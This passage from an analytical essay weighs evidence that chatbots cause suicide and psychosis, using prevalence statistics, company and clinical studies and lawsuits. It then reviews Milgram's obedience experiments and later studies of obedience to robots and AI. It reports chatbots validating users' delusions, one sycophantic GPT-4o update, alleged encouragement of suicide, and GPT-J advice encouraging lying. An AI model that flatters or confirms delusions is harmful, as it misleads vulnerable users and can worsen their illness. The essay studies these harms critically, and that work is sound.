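About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If a chatbot has 100 million users and they die by suicide at the same rate, about 14,000 of them will do so each year, or about 270 a week, even if the chatbot has no effect. The plaintiffs' memorandum in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* puts ChatGPT's weekly users in the United States at 67.7 million in August 2025, which would mean about 9,500 suicides a year at that rate.

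*Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of people used chatbots for their mental health. If the same is true of these 14,000 people, between 3,500 and 7,000 of them would have left behind a conversation about their distress. The existence of such a conversation is therefore very weak evidence that the chatbot caused the act, and what the chatbot wrote in it matters much more.

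Suppose the chatbot raises the suicide rate among its users by 1%. That would mean 140 more deaths a year, over four times the number of suits in the San Francisco proceeding, some of which don't involve a death. Nobody could detect the increase in the statistics, because a yearly total of around 14,000 typically varies by about 120 (the square root of 14,000) by chance alone. It would be even harder to detect in national figures, which mix users with non-users and also change with the economy, drug use and medical care. National figures could also show only the net effect, so if a chatbot led 140 people to suicide and talked another 140 out of it, the total would not change.

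A single case can be fairly convincing evidence that a chatbot caused an act if the act is unusual, but it is much weaker evidence if the act is common. Thousands of people would die by suicide even if chatbots didn't exist, but hardly anyone would replace table salt with sodium bromide, so coincidence probably doesn't explain why one man did so after consulting ChatGPT.

### What the companies have measured

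*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives OpenAI's estimates of the share of users who show signs of three problems in a given week. The last column applies these estimates to 100 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 70,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 150,000 |
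| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 150,000 |

For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones. Some users appear in more than one row.

OpenAI's detection system has to find rare events among many more ordinary ones, so even a small error rate can distort its estimates. Suppose 7 of every 10,000 users are having a psychotic or manic emergency. A system that catches all 7 but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others will flag about 17 people per 10,000. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms and warns that its estimates may change materially. The system will also miss people who hide their condition. Because different people may be in trouble each week, the share over a whole year could be much higher than in a single week.

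The estimates describe the users' condition, not ChatGPT's effect on it. At the rates above, about 270 of 100 million users would die by suicide in an average week. Even if all 270 were among the 150,000 who showed signs of planning, more than 99.8% of that group would not die by suicide that week.

To estimate how often ChatGPT pushed users toward harm, one would need to know how often it replied badly. OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it did not publish the rate itself. In a test of deliberately difficult conversations, 91% of the updated model's replies were satisfactory, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI cautions that such tests don't represent normal use. The standard for a satisfactory reply is also uncertain, since clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of the replies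 they judged.

Anthropic researchers came closer to measuring bad replies. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with the company's chatbot, Claude, during one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, Claude models read and rated the conversations. The researchers were looking for "disempowerment", which they define as holding false beliefs about reality, making value judgments that are not authentically one's own, or acting against one's own values. The models rated about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) as having severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. In about 1 in 300, they rated the user as severely vulnerable, for example because the person was in an acute crisis.

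Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% the user seemed to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. They think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never tell it so.

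The method has other gaps. The first filter removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, so the study provides little evidence about planned violence. Around 40% of the conversations were about software, which lowers the overall rates. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment. Most importantly, users commonly sought out the distorted beliefs and built on them, so some might have come to believe the same things without Claude.

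### Patient records and self-reports

Medical records have the advantage that a clinician has seen the patient. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients for terms such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Chatbot use seemed to have worsened the illness of 38 patients (about 0.07%), most often by strengthening delusions. The researchers could find only what staff had written down, and they say the study does not document a direct causal relationship. Some other patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms.

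Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose chatbot use had apparently worsened their psychosis. They compare this share of patients, counted over more than three years, with OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two figures measure different things, so their similarity means little.

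The Vanderbilt study is more useful for what it shows about the chatbot's role. The researchers sorted the 28 cases using categories that roughly match the different meanings of "caused":

- In 3 cases the chatbot was a catalyst, which means that it set off symptoms in someone previously healthy.
- In 18 it was an amplifier, which made existing symptoms worse by validating distorted ideas.
- In 6 it was the object of the delusion.

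No case fitted the remaining category, delusions that the user and the chatbot created together, and one case fitted no category. If the cases were sorted correctly, chatbots worsened psychosis much more often than they started it. However, the researchers worked from clinicians' notes, not chat logs, and the rating system has not been clinically validated.

Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 patients with psychosis whose chatbot use was harmless. This does not show that chatbots drive healthy people into psychosis, because 25 of the 28 had a history of psychiatric medication and 16 had previously been in a psychiatric hospital. Bergson and colleagues suggest instead that the early phase of a psychotic illness may make people especially vulnerable.

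Self-reports can include people who never saw a psychiatrist. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that a support group, The Human Line Project, had collected from people who believed a chatbot had harmed them or someone close to them. Raters found delusions in 102 of the accounts, and the chatbot had validated the beliefs in about half of those. Four accounts described a suicide and five described harm to others. Since everyone had come forward to report harm, the study cannot show how common such harm is.

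The accounts differed depending on who gave them. Of the people writing about themselves, 55% mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 9% of the relatives and friends writing about someone else. The form for relatives and friends did not ask about earlier diagnoses, so the combined figure of 32% is probably too low. That form did ask directly about isolation, which relatives and friends reported far more often than affected people did.

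Most of the harm in these accounts began between April and September 2025, shortly after OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it soon admitted was too sycophantic. The timing is consistent with sycophancy having caused the harm. But more people were using chatbots by then, only 86 accounts gave a date, and the survey opened in August 2025, when people would have remembered recent events best.

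Because the evidence shows association but not causation, *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis" to the popular "AI psychosis". Doctors treating an individual patient can sometimes say more about the cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* reports that the patient's doctors concluded the chatbot was one of several interacting factors but not the primary cause.

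### The argument over prior vulnerability

Companies often respond to these cases by pointing to the user's history. In Adam Raine's case, OpenAI cited his earlier suicidal thoughts and ChatGPT's repeated referrals to help, and told the court that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to Claims Journal, the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

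The plaintiffs treat vulnerability as a reason for more care. In their memorandum in the coordinated cases, they argue that humanlike design is "foreseeably harmful to vulnerable users" and that ChatGPT fails to make use of moments when a user expresses doubt. Evidence of such moments would strengthen their case for causation, because a reply is most likely to sway a person who is still undecided. They also argue that the danger was often visible. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 messages in Raine's case as related to self-harm. In a suit described in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that he told ChatGPT about his delusions and that it deepened them and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

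Vulnerability makes it more likely that a person would have acted without the chatbot, but it can also make encouragement more dangerous. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 people with no history of suicidal thoughts would die by suicide over some period, compared with 100 in 100,000 people with such a history. If a chatbot's encouragement raises both rates by half, it adds 0.5 deaths per 100,000 people in the first group and 50 in the second. Nearly all these extra deaths are among vulnerable people. Yet 100 of the 150 deaths in that group would have happened anyway, so for any one of them the odds are two to one that the chatbot made no difference. A company could therefore be right in most individual cases that the person would have died anyway, even if its chatbot caused some of the deaths.

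The real size of the increase is unknown. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's vulnerabilities interact with a chatbot's sycophancy and false statements to produce delusions, but they call this mechanism provisional. Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations with potential for disempowerment, signs of actual harm were more common when users were more vulnerable. This fits the plaintiffs' argument, but vulnerable people may also be more likely to adopt false beliefs or regret their actions without a chatbot. To separate the chatbot's effect from the effect of vulnerability, researchers would need to compare vulnerable users with equally vulnerable people who did not use a chatbot, or who used one that replied differently.

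### Selective reporting

The cases the public hears about are not a random sample. Journalists prefer deaths and strange conversations, and many cases reach them through press releases from the plaintiffs' lawyers. The number of lawsuits also depends on how many families find a lawyer. In July 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers told a judge that the suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Such a rise would not mean that harm had doubled. Repetition can also make a few vivid stories seem like many, as in some panics over online challenges.

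Claims can become stronger or less accurate in retelling. A machine-written entry in an international incident database, OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), cites the Danish study and states that chatbot use "directly led to" worse mental health and suicides, although the researchers had said they could not show this. It also reports 54,000 patients without mentioning that only 38 seemed to have been harmed. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025), a list of harms drawn partly from news reports, understates one case by describing a conversation about killing the Queen as a test of Replika. The user was Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into Windsor Castle.

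Other cases never become public. Families may be unable to open a dead relative's account or may not think to look, and survivors may be ashamed. Morrin and colleagues note that delusional people often don't recognise their delusion, which makes them less likely to report it. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study, told Aarhus University that its cases were only "the tip of the iceberg", though he thought part of the increase over time came from greater awareness among staff. The public cases also leave out people whom a chatbot persuaded to call a friend or see a doctor, since they have no reason to sue and may never mention the conversation.

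## Obedience to human authority

Unlike the chatbot cases, an experiment lets a researcher decide what an authority orders, change one detail and count how many people still obey. Stanley Milgram ran such experiments at Yale University between August 1961 and May 1962, and most later research on obedience repeats, explains or disputes his results. His best-known result, that 65% of participants obeyed fully, comes from a single version of the experiment. Across 20 comparable versions, the share ranged from 2.5% to 92.5%.

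### The procedure and the 1963 result

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the first version of the experiment. Milgram recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from New Haven and nearby towns, using a newspaper advertisement and letters inviting them to a study of memory and learning. The men included postal clerks, teachers, salesmen, engineers and labourers. Each received $4.50 and was told the money was his for turning up, whatever happened afterwards.

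At the laboratory each man met two people working for Milgram. A biology teacher in a grey technician's coat played the experimenter, and a mild-mannered accountant of 47 posed as another volunteer. The experimenter said he was studying how punishment affects learning, and the two men drew slips of paper to decide who would teach and who would learn. Both slips read "Teacher", so the real participant always got that role. The experimenter then strapped the accountant into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist. He said the shocks could be extremely painful but would cause no permanent tissue damage.

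The teacher sat in front of 30 switches that ran from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. Their labels went from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". He received one real shock of 45 volts, and all the others were fake. He had to read out word pairs, test the learner on them, and press the next switch up after every wrong answer, announcing the voltage first. The learner followed a script with about three wrong answers for each correct one.

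In this version the learner did not protest until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. The experimenter told the teacher to count silence as a wrong answer. The learner pounded again at 315 volts, and after that the teacher heard nothing from him. In most of the later versions the learner complained aloud, demanded to be let out at 150 volts and eventually screamed.

If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter had four prods to use in order, moving to the next only if the last one failed. The first was a polite "Please continue". The second said that the experiment needed him to carry on, and the third that carrying on was essential. The fourth told him that he had no choice. A teacher who still refused after the fourth prod could stop.

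None of the 40 men stopped before 300 volts. Fourteen refused to go on at some point between 300 and 375 volts, and the other 26 continued to 450. *The Perils of Obedience* reports that psychology students at Yale had predicted about 1% would go that far, and psychiatrists about one in a thousand. Many of the men who obeyed plainly hated what they were doing. They sweated, trembled, stuttered and dug their fingernails into their skin, and 14 of the 40 participants had fits of nervous laughter. Most of those who continued therefore seem to have been obeying, not simply trusting an expert.

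### Whether participants believed the shocks were real

If the men had guessed that the shocks were fake, pressing the switches would be weak evidence that they would obey orders to hurt someone. Milgram reported that nearly all of them believed the shocks were real. When he asked how painful the last shocks they gave had been, the average answer was 13.4 out of 14.

*Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) presents an analysis from Milgram's archive, in which his assistant Taketo Murata compared participants' beliefs with the shocks they gave. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed that they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than people who had doubts. Gina Perry told PsyPost that obedience was therefore less automatic than Milgram claimed. In a 2012 book, she had reported that about half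 of participants fully believed that they were causing pain, and that two-thirds of those believers disobeyed.

In these figures, a third of the full believers still obeyed to the end, hundreds of times the rate the psychiatrists expected. The figures also depend on what participants said afterwards about their beliefs. Those who had gone up to 450 volts had a strong motive to remember doubting that the shocks were real, and this alone could produce a link between doubt and obedience.

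Interviews held immediately after the sessions have a similar problem. Most obedient participants interviewed said the learner had not really been harmed (Jarrett, 2017, *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not really dangerous*). But a participant might say this because he had seen through the deception, or because he trusted the experimenter's assurance that the shocks caused no permanent tissue damage. In the second case, he believed the shocks were real and let an authority persuade him they were safe, much as a patient might accept a doctor's bad advice.

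The trembling and sweating are hard to explain if most participants thought the experiment was staged. Still, how much disbelief affected the results remains uncertain, and the surest way to avoid the problem is to drop the deception. Caspar (2021), in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, had volunteers take turns giving each other real, mildly painful shocks on an experimenter's orders. Nobody could doubt the pain, but the harm was far smaller than in Milgram's cover story.

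### What raised and lowered obedience

Milgram ran 23 versions of the procedure, usually with 40 people each and sometimes with 20. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled the 21 versions in which obeying meant going to 450 volts. Of the 740 participants in these versions, 323 (43.6%) did so, which means most refused at some point. The table lists some of the versions.

| Version | Went to 450 volts | Share |
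|---|---|---|
| Learner only pounds on the wall (the 1963 result) | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Learner protests aloud from the next room | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand on a shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Experimenter leaves and is available by telephone | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Two experimenters disagree about continuing | 4 of 20 | 20% |
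| Two fellow teachers refuse | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Two fellow teachers urge the participant on | 29 of 40 | 72.5% |
| Someone else presses the switches | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |

The same orders from the same man could have a very large effect or almost none, depending on the circumstances. Without orders, 2.5% of teachers chose the highest shock. Orders raised that share by about 60 percentage points when the experimenter was in the room, by 20 when he was on the telephone, and by 7.5 when two other teachers had just defied him.

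Haslam and colleagues used a regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant, and found eight features that affected obedience. People obeyed less when the learner was physically closer, when they knew him personally and when they had to press the switch themselves. They also obeyed less when the experimenter was farther away and when a group of other teachers refused.

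The other three concerned the experimenter's orders. Whether he explicitly told people to raise the voltage had the strongest effect of all. In the versions where he left the level to the participants, 12% reached 450 volts, compared with 49% in the other versions. Consistency also mattered, as a second experimenter who wanted to stop almost cancelled out the influence of the one who wanted to go on.

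The last of the eight factors, the legitimacy of the person in charge, had the opposite effect to the one Milgram expected, with illegitimate authority apparently producing more obedience. Haslam and colleagues warn that this may be a statistical artefact, since only two small versions tested illegitimate authority. In one version, the experimenter left the choice of shock level open and a confederate posing as a fellow participant proposed higher shocks. Only 4 of 20 participants obeyed. When the experimenter instead put a confederate in charge before leaving the room, 11 of 20 obeyed. Haslam and colleagues suspect that the lack of an order explains the lower figure better than the confederate's lack of rank, which is the usual textbook explanation.

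The university's prestige also seems to have mattered little. In one version of Milgram's experiment at Yale, 26 of 40 people obeyed fully. Writers often contrast this with a similar version in a shabby office in Bridgeport, where 19 of 40 did. But when Milgram repeated the Yale version with different actors, only 20 of 40 obeyed. Obedience fell almost as much with the new actors as with the move to Bridgeport, and with 40 people per version, either drop could be chance.

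#### Selective reporting and the charge of manufactured pessimism

Milgram's 1974 book covered only 18 of the 23 versions of his obedience experiment. It left out the version with friends and relatives, which had one of the lowest obedience rates. Haslam and colleagues checked ten textbooks and found that they mentioned fewer than eight versions on average. Nine versions appeared in none of them. Not all the omissions made people seem more obedient, since none of the textbooks discussed the version in which 92.5% obeyed.

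Lönnqvist (2026), in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, argues that the bleak moral of Milgram's obedience experiments was constructed rather than discovered. According to other researchers' archival work, which he cites, Milgram adjusted his procedure until it produced high obedience, timed the first sessions to coincide with the climax of the trial of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, and edited a teaching film to play down resistance. Interviewers also pressed participants to explain their actions as obedience even when they offered other reasons. In Lönnqvist's view, journals, the press and textbooks then rewarded the bleak account because it attracted attention and because a public that believes people are morally weak has more use for psychologists.

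The charge is stronger against the lesson people drew from the experiments than against the results themselves. Saying that "two-thirds of people will kill if ordered to" leaves out the versions in which most people refused, and presents a result from a procedure tuned to produce obedience as a fact about human nature. But a procedure adjusted until people obey still shows that they obey under those conditions, and Lönnqvist accepts that the experiments demonstrate the influence of situations. His explanation for their popularity is harder to test than his account of the archive. He counted pages in three textbooks and found that about 78% of those he classified covered negative topics, such as prejudice and aggression, while the rest covered helping and cooperation. However, a chapter on prejudice may spend many of its pages on how to reduce it.

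### Replications that stop at 150 volts

No ethics board today would let a researcher put people through what Milgram's participants endured, but the psychologist Jerry Burger found a partial substitute using the original data. In Milgram's fifth version, the learner first demanded to be released at 150 volts, and 79% of the people who continued past that point went to 450. Burger called 150 volts "something of a 'point of no return'" in an account for the Association for Psychological Science. An experimenter can therefore stop there and estimate how many participants would have gone to 450.

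In Burger's replication, published in 2009, 70% of participants were willing to go past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in the 1960s, according to The Psychologist. If those participants had been as likely to continue to the end as people were in 1961 (79%), full obedience would have been about 55%, compared with Milgram's 65%. Burger screened out volunteers who might find the procedure too stressful, which may have raised or lowered the result.

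One of his findings conflicts with Milgram's. Participants who first watched a confederate refuse to go on obeyed about as often as the others. Obedience fell sharply when Milgram used two confederates who refused, so one may not be enough, although a single dissenter can make people much less likely to go along with a group's judgement.

Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues (2017) used Burger's shortened procedure in Poland and found obedience about as high as in Milgram's studies (*Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?*). The same laboratory later found that the sex of the experimenter made no difference (Grzyb, Doliński and Cantarero, 2025, *Authority Knows No Gender*). In another experiment, the researchers recruited people online and replaced the large shock generator with a small device connected to a computer. They varied whether participants came to a university or a different setting,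 and whether they were told the study served science or marketing. Neither the place nor the stated purpose significantly changed how many obeyed (Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues, 2025, *Doubting the power of prestige*). Together with the Bridgeport result, this suggests that an authority does not need the backing of a famous institution to be obeyed.

In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) counted Polish participants as obedient if they pressed the tenth switch, at 150 volts, and 90% did so in the standard condition. For ethical reasons, the study removed the learner's demand to be let out. The 70% who obeyed in Burger's study had heard that demand and were prepared to continue anyway. The two rates therefore measure different things, and Burger's 79% cannot be used to estimate how many of the Polish participants would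 have continued to 450 volts.

### Why people obeyed

Milgram thought that people under authority can enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and no longer feel fully responsible for what they do. If he was right, orders should reduce people's sense of responsibility, and anything that restores it should reduce obedience.

The first prediction has some support. *Obedience induces agentic shifts* builds on earlier experiments in which people perceived a longer delay between an act and its result when they acted under orders than when they chose freely. Psychologists use this longer delay as an indirect sign that someone feels less in control of an outcome. Milgram's participants gave more ambiguous answers. When he asked them to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering, those who had obeyed assigned only slightly more to the experimenter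 than to themselves. However, they answered after the event, when guilt may already have set in.

To test the second prediction, Grzyb and Dolinski had 40 people spend eight minutes teaching the learner his syllables before testing him, on the theory that a teacher feels responsible for a pupil's mistakes. Another 40 only tested him. Nine of the teachers refused before the end, compared with four of those who only tested him, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the experimenter had to prod the teachers significantly more often. Grzyb and Dolinski's conclusion that the few minutes of teaching had a tremendous influence is too strong. One of their statistical tests favoured no difference in full obedience by about seven to one, and the teachers had also spent more time with the learner.

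#### Identification with the experimenter's goals

In *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, Haslam and Reicher (2012) argue that people do harm because they identify with an authority who presents it as virtuous, not because they passively give up responsibility. (Alexander Haslam is not the Haslam who led the 2014 synthesis.) On this account, called engaged followership, Milgram's participants continued because they wanted to help science. The account predicts that appealing to the value of the research will work better than giving an order, and that people will go further for a cause they respect more.

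The experimenter in Milgram's study had four prods for participants who hesitated. The first three sound like requests or justifications, and only the fourth is plainly an order. The fourth prod always failed in the original sessions. In 2011, Burger and two colleagues examined the prods in their replication of the study and found that people became less likely to comply as the prods grew more forceful. These results seem to support the idea that people resist orders, but the experimenter used the fourth prod only on people who had already resisted the other three. They were the most reluctant participants, so almost anything he said might have failed.

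In a later experiment that directly compared orders with appeals to science, the most successful instruction was an appeal to science (University of Queensland, 2014). Grzyb and Dolinski object that this experiment took place online and that nobody in it inflicted harm or faced real pressure. Other evidence is also weak. In *Engaged followership and toxic science*, Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) found in two studies that people followed harmful instructions for longer when they thought they were helping neuroscience rather than social science, but a third study did not replicate the result. In *Shock Treatment*, Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) restaged five of Milgram's versions with professional actors who did not know what would happen. Resistance depended on whether the actors identified more with the experimenter or the learner, but only 14 actors took part, about three per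 version.

The Polish marketing experiment is a problem for this explanation, since people obeyed as readily for a commercial test as for science. Recordings from Milgram's laboratory also count against it. David Kaposi and David Sumeghy checked 136 of the original tapes to see whether participants followed the five steps required for each shock, from reading the question to reading out the correct answer. Petrova (2026) reports in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments* that no fully obedient participant followed the procedure throughout. They broke it in 48.4% of their shock sequences, most often by reading the next question while the learner was screaming, so he could not have heard it. Participants who eventually refused had broken it in 30.6% of theirs.

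Kaposi and Sumeghy conclude that the obedient participants were carrying out violence that no longer had a scientific purpose, and that the experimenter's silence signalled that this was acceptable. People who cared about the memory study would hardly have ruined it in this way. But the tapes don't reveal motives, and a frightened person who rushes through the questions to end the ordeal may still believe in the research. The comparison between obedient participants and those who refused is also flawed, because errors increased once the learner began to protest, and those who refused left before the protests were at their worst.

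In earlier work on 140 tapes, Kaposi found that the experimenter said "Please continue" almost three times as often as all the other prods combined, and that it nearly always worked. The experimenter's arguments usually failed, and participants often left soon afterwards, Kaposi wrote in The Open University's *‘Please continue’*. The experimenter often went beyond the four scripted prods, and critics have complained that this might have inflated the results. If his improvised arguments mostly failed, they probably did not inflate the results by much, but any extra pressure makes the results harder to compare with those of modern replications, which keep to the script.

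#### Small steps and an awkward refusal

Another explanation is that the shocks increase gradually. The first is only 15 volts, and each one after it is barely stronger than the last. Someone who has just given 195 volts has no obvious reason to refuse 210, and refusing would mean admitting that the earlier shocks were wrong too. If this explanation is right, people should stop when something new happens rather than at an arbitrary voltage, and that is roughly what they did. In the 1963 version, 9 of the 14 refusals came just after one of the two times the learner pounded on the wall, and in the fifth version the critical point was 150 volts.

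Small steps cannot explain the differences between the versions, though they may make it easier to continue. The switches went up by 15 volts whether the experimenter stayed in the room or left, but obedience fell from 62.5% to 22.5% when the experimenter left.

The experimenter's absence matters more if people obey because they dread a confrontation. Milgram noted that participants feared seeming arrogant or rude. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis that divided versions of his experiment by whether a person who wanted to stop had to defy the experimenter openly. An average of 54.6% went to the end in versions that required open defiance, compared with 11.3% in those that did not. Milgram later wrote that some people in the telephone version gave lower shocks than they were supposed to and assured the experimenter that they were following instructions. These people still felt responsible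 and wanted to spare the learner without having an argument.

Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb combine several of these ideas. According to Medical Xpress (2024), they describe the participant as torn between not wanting to hurt the learner and not wanting to let down the experimenter. Obedience should then fall whenever hurting the learner becomes more unpleasant or refusing becomes easier, and most of the variations fit this prediction. Haslam and colleagues compared the two sides of this conflict and found that features connected with the experimenter predicted obedience about as well as features connected with the learner. The theory's weakness is that it can fit almost any result, since researchers can decide after seeing the result which side of the conflict was stronger.

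No single explanation fully accounts for obedience to authority, but those that stress the immediate social situation have held up better than those that stress deference to prestige or devotion to science. They leave open how much of this social pressure remains when the authority is a machine, which can't be embarrassed by a refusal.

### Nurses and a false policeman

Milgram's participants were doing an unfamiliar task in an unfamiliar place. The psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues studied professionals at work instead. In their study, published in 1966, a stranger claiming to be a doctor telephoned 22 nurses on hospital wards. He asked each nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten and said he would sign the order when he arrived. The label on the box gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose. Hospital rules also barred nurses from taking such instructions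 by telephone and from giving drugs that were not on the ward's approved list.

Twenty-one of the 22 nurses prepared to give the drug, which was a harmless sugar pill, but an observer stopped them before they reached the patient. When Hofling's team described the situation to 12 other nurses, 10 said that they would refuse. No nurse would have given a patient an unknown drug at twice the maximum dose without an order, so the order accounted for nearly all of the 95% compliance rate.

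Some of this compliance may not have been obedience. Only about half of the nurses who complied said afterwards that they had noticed the excessive dose. The others had no doubts about the dose to overcome, so they were closer to trusting an expert than to obeying one, although the danger to a patient would have been the same.

Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson got nearly the opposite result in 1977. They thought Hofling's nurses had been at a disadvantage because they had never heard of the drug and had little chance to talk to anyone. In their study, a caller using the name of a real doctor at the hospital ordered an overdose of Valium, a drug every nurse knew. The nurses could speak to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 were ready to give the dose.

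The name of a known doctor should have made the order more convincing, so the low rate probably came from the nurses' knowledge and the chance to check the order with someone. Rank and Jacobson changed both at once, so their study cannot separate the two effects. Nurses may also have become more willing to question doctors in the eleven years between the two studies. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat 21 out of 22 as the normal rate at which nurses obey dangerous orders.

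Between the early 1990s and 2004, a man telephoned American fast-food restaurants and shops, claimed to be a police officer, and told managers that an employee was suspected of theft. He then directed them to detain and strip-search the employee. Police learned of about 70 such calls in some 30 states.

The best-documented call was to a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, on 9 April 2004, where a security camera recorded what followed. The caller told an assistant manager to search an 18-year-old employee, first her belongings and then her clothes. When the manager had to return to work, the caller had her bring in her fiancé to guard the employee. Over the next two hours, the fiancé followed instructions that ended in sexual assault. The call ended only after a maintenance worker refused to take part. The assistant manager then phoned her boss, whom the caller had claimed to have on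 another line, and found that he knew nothing about it.

The requests grew in small steps, like the shocks in Milgram's laboratory, and a newcomer who arrived when they were at their worst refused at once. But the fiancé had also arrived partway through, and he obeyed. The caller had no uniform and no one could see him, so their obedience is surprising given the results of Milgram's telephone version. Unlike Milgram's experimenter, who left people to get on with the task, the caller stayed on the line throughout, giving orders and answering doubts. He was also posing as a policeman, and police can arrest people. The young woman said she had been afraid of losing her job and going to jail, and Milgram's participants faced no comparable threat. She is also the rare example in this literature of someone who obeyed orders to let herself be harmed.

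The courts did not accept the orders as an excuse. The fiancé went to prison for five years, and the assistant manager received probation. A jury acquitted the man accused of making the call. The 70 known calls do not show how often managers complied, because most of those who hung up had little reason to report it.

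## Orders and advice from machines compared with those from people

Researchers have tested whether people defer to machines as they do to other people by keeping an order or a piece of advice the same and changing only its source. In some of these experiments, people complied with the machine about as often as with the person, and in others much less often. None of the experiments found clearly more compliance with the machine.

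### Similar compliance

Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, used the shortened version of Milgram's procedure, which stops at 150 volts. A professor gave the orders to 20 people and a humanoid robot gave them to another 20. In each group, 18 people pressed all ten switches. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, one person defied the professor at the seventh switch and one at the ninth, while both people who defied the robot did so at the eighth.

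The experiment is good evidence that most people will obey a robot in this situation. When 18 of 20 people obey, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well) is roughly 70% to 97%. The experiment is much weaker evidence that the robot and the professor were equally effective, because the true gap between them could be about 20 percentage points in either direction. Since 18 of 20 people obeyed the professor, the difference would have been statistically significant (by Fisher's exact test) only if 11 or fewer of 20 had obeyed the robot. Differences are also hard to detect with this procedure because nearly everyone obeys. A version that more people refuse, such as Milgram's with the learner in the same room, might make any difference easier to detect.

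The strongest evidence of equal compliance comes from a much larger online experiment about a pointless rule. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, showed 977 Americans a screen with 20 coins, each worth 10 cents. One coin disappeared every second until participants pressed a button to keep the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign changed to a plus, which took 12 seconds and cost them $1.20. Nobody punished them for breaking the rule, and following it helped no one. The researchers told half of the participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule and the other half that a fellow user of the recruitment site had. Compliance was 64.3% for ChatGPT and 63.9% for the person.

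With nearly 500 people in each group, this result rules out a large difference. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 6 points in one direction to 6 points in the other, and a formal test excluded any difference above 6.7 points, a threshold the researchers took from earlier work. Hardly anyone would have let money vanish without the rule, so the rule probably explains almost all of the compliance.

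However, participants only saw ChatGPT named on the screen as the source of the rule. It did not talk to them, give reasons or object when they broke the rule. In earlier experiments of this kind, compliance also hardly depended on whether the rule came from the experimenter, a stranger, a political ally or a political opponent. People may follow written rules in an experiment whoever wrote them. The result shows that attributing a rule to ChatGPT did not reduce compliance, but it does not show that ChatGPT has authority of its own.

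Advice to cheat also worked about equally well whether it came from a person or a machine. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result. Pay rose from £0.50 for reporting a one to £3 for a six. Before reporting, most participants read short advice encouraging either honesty or lying. Other participants had written some of the texts, and GPT-J, an early and fairly small language model, had generated the rest.

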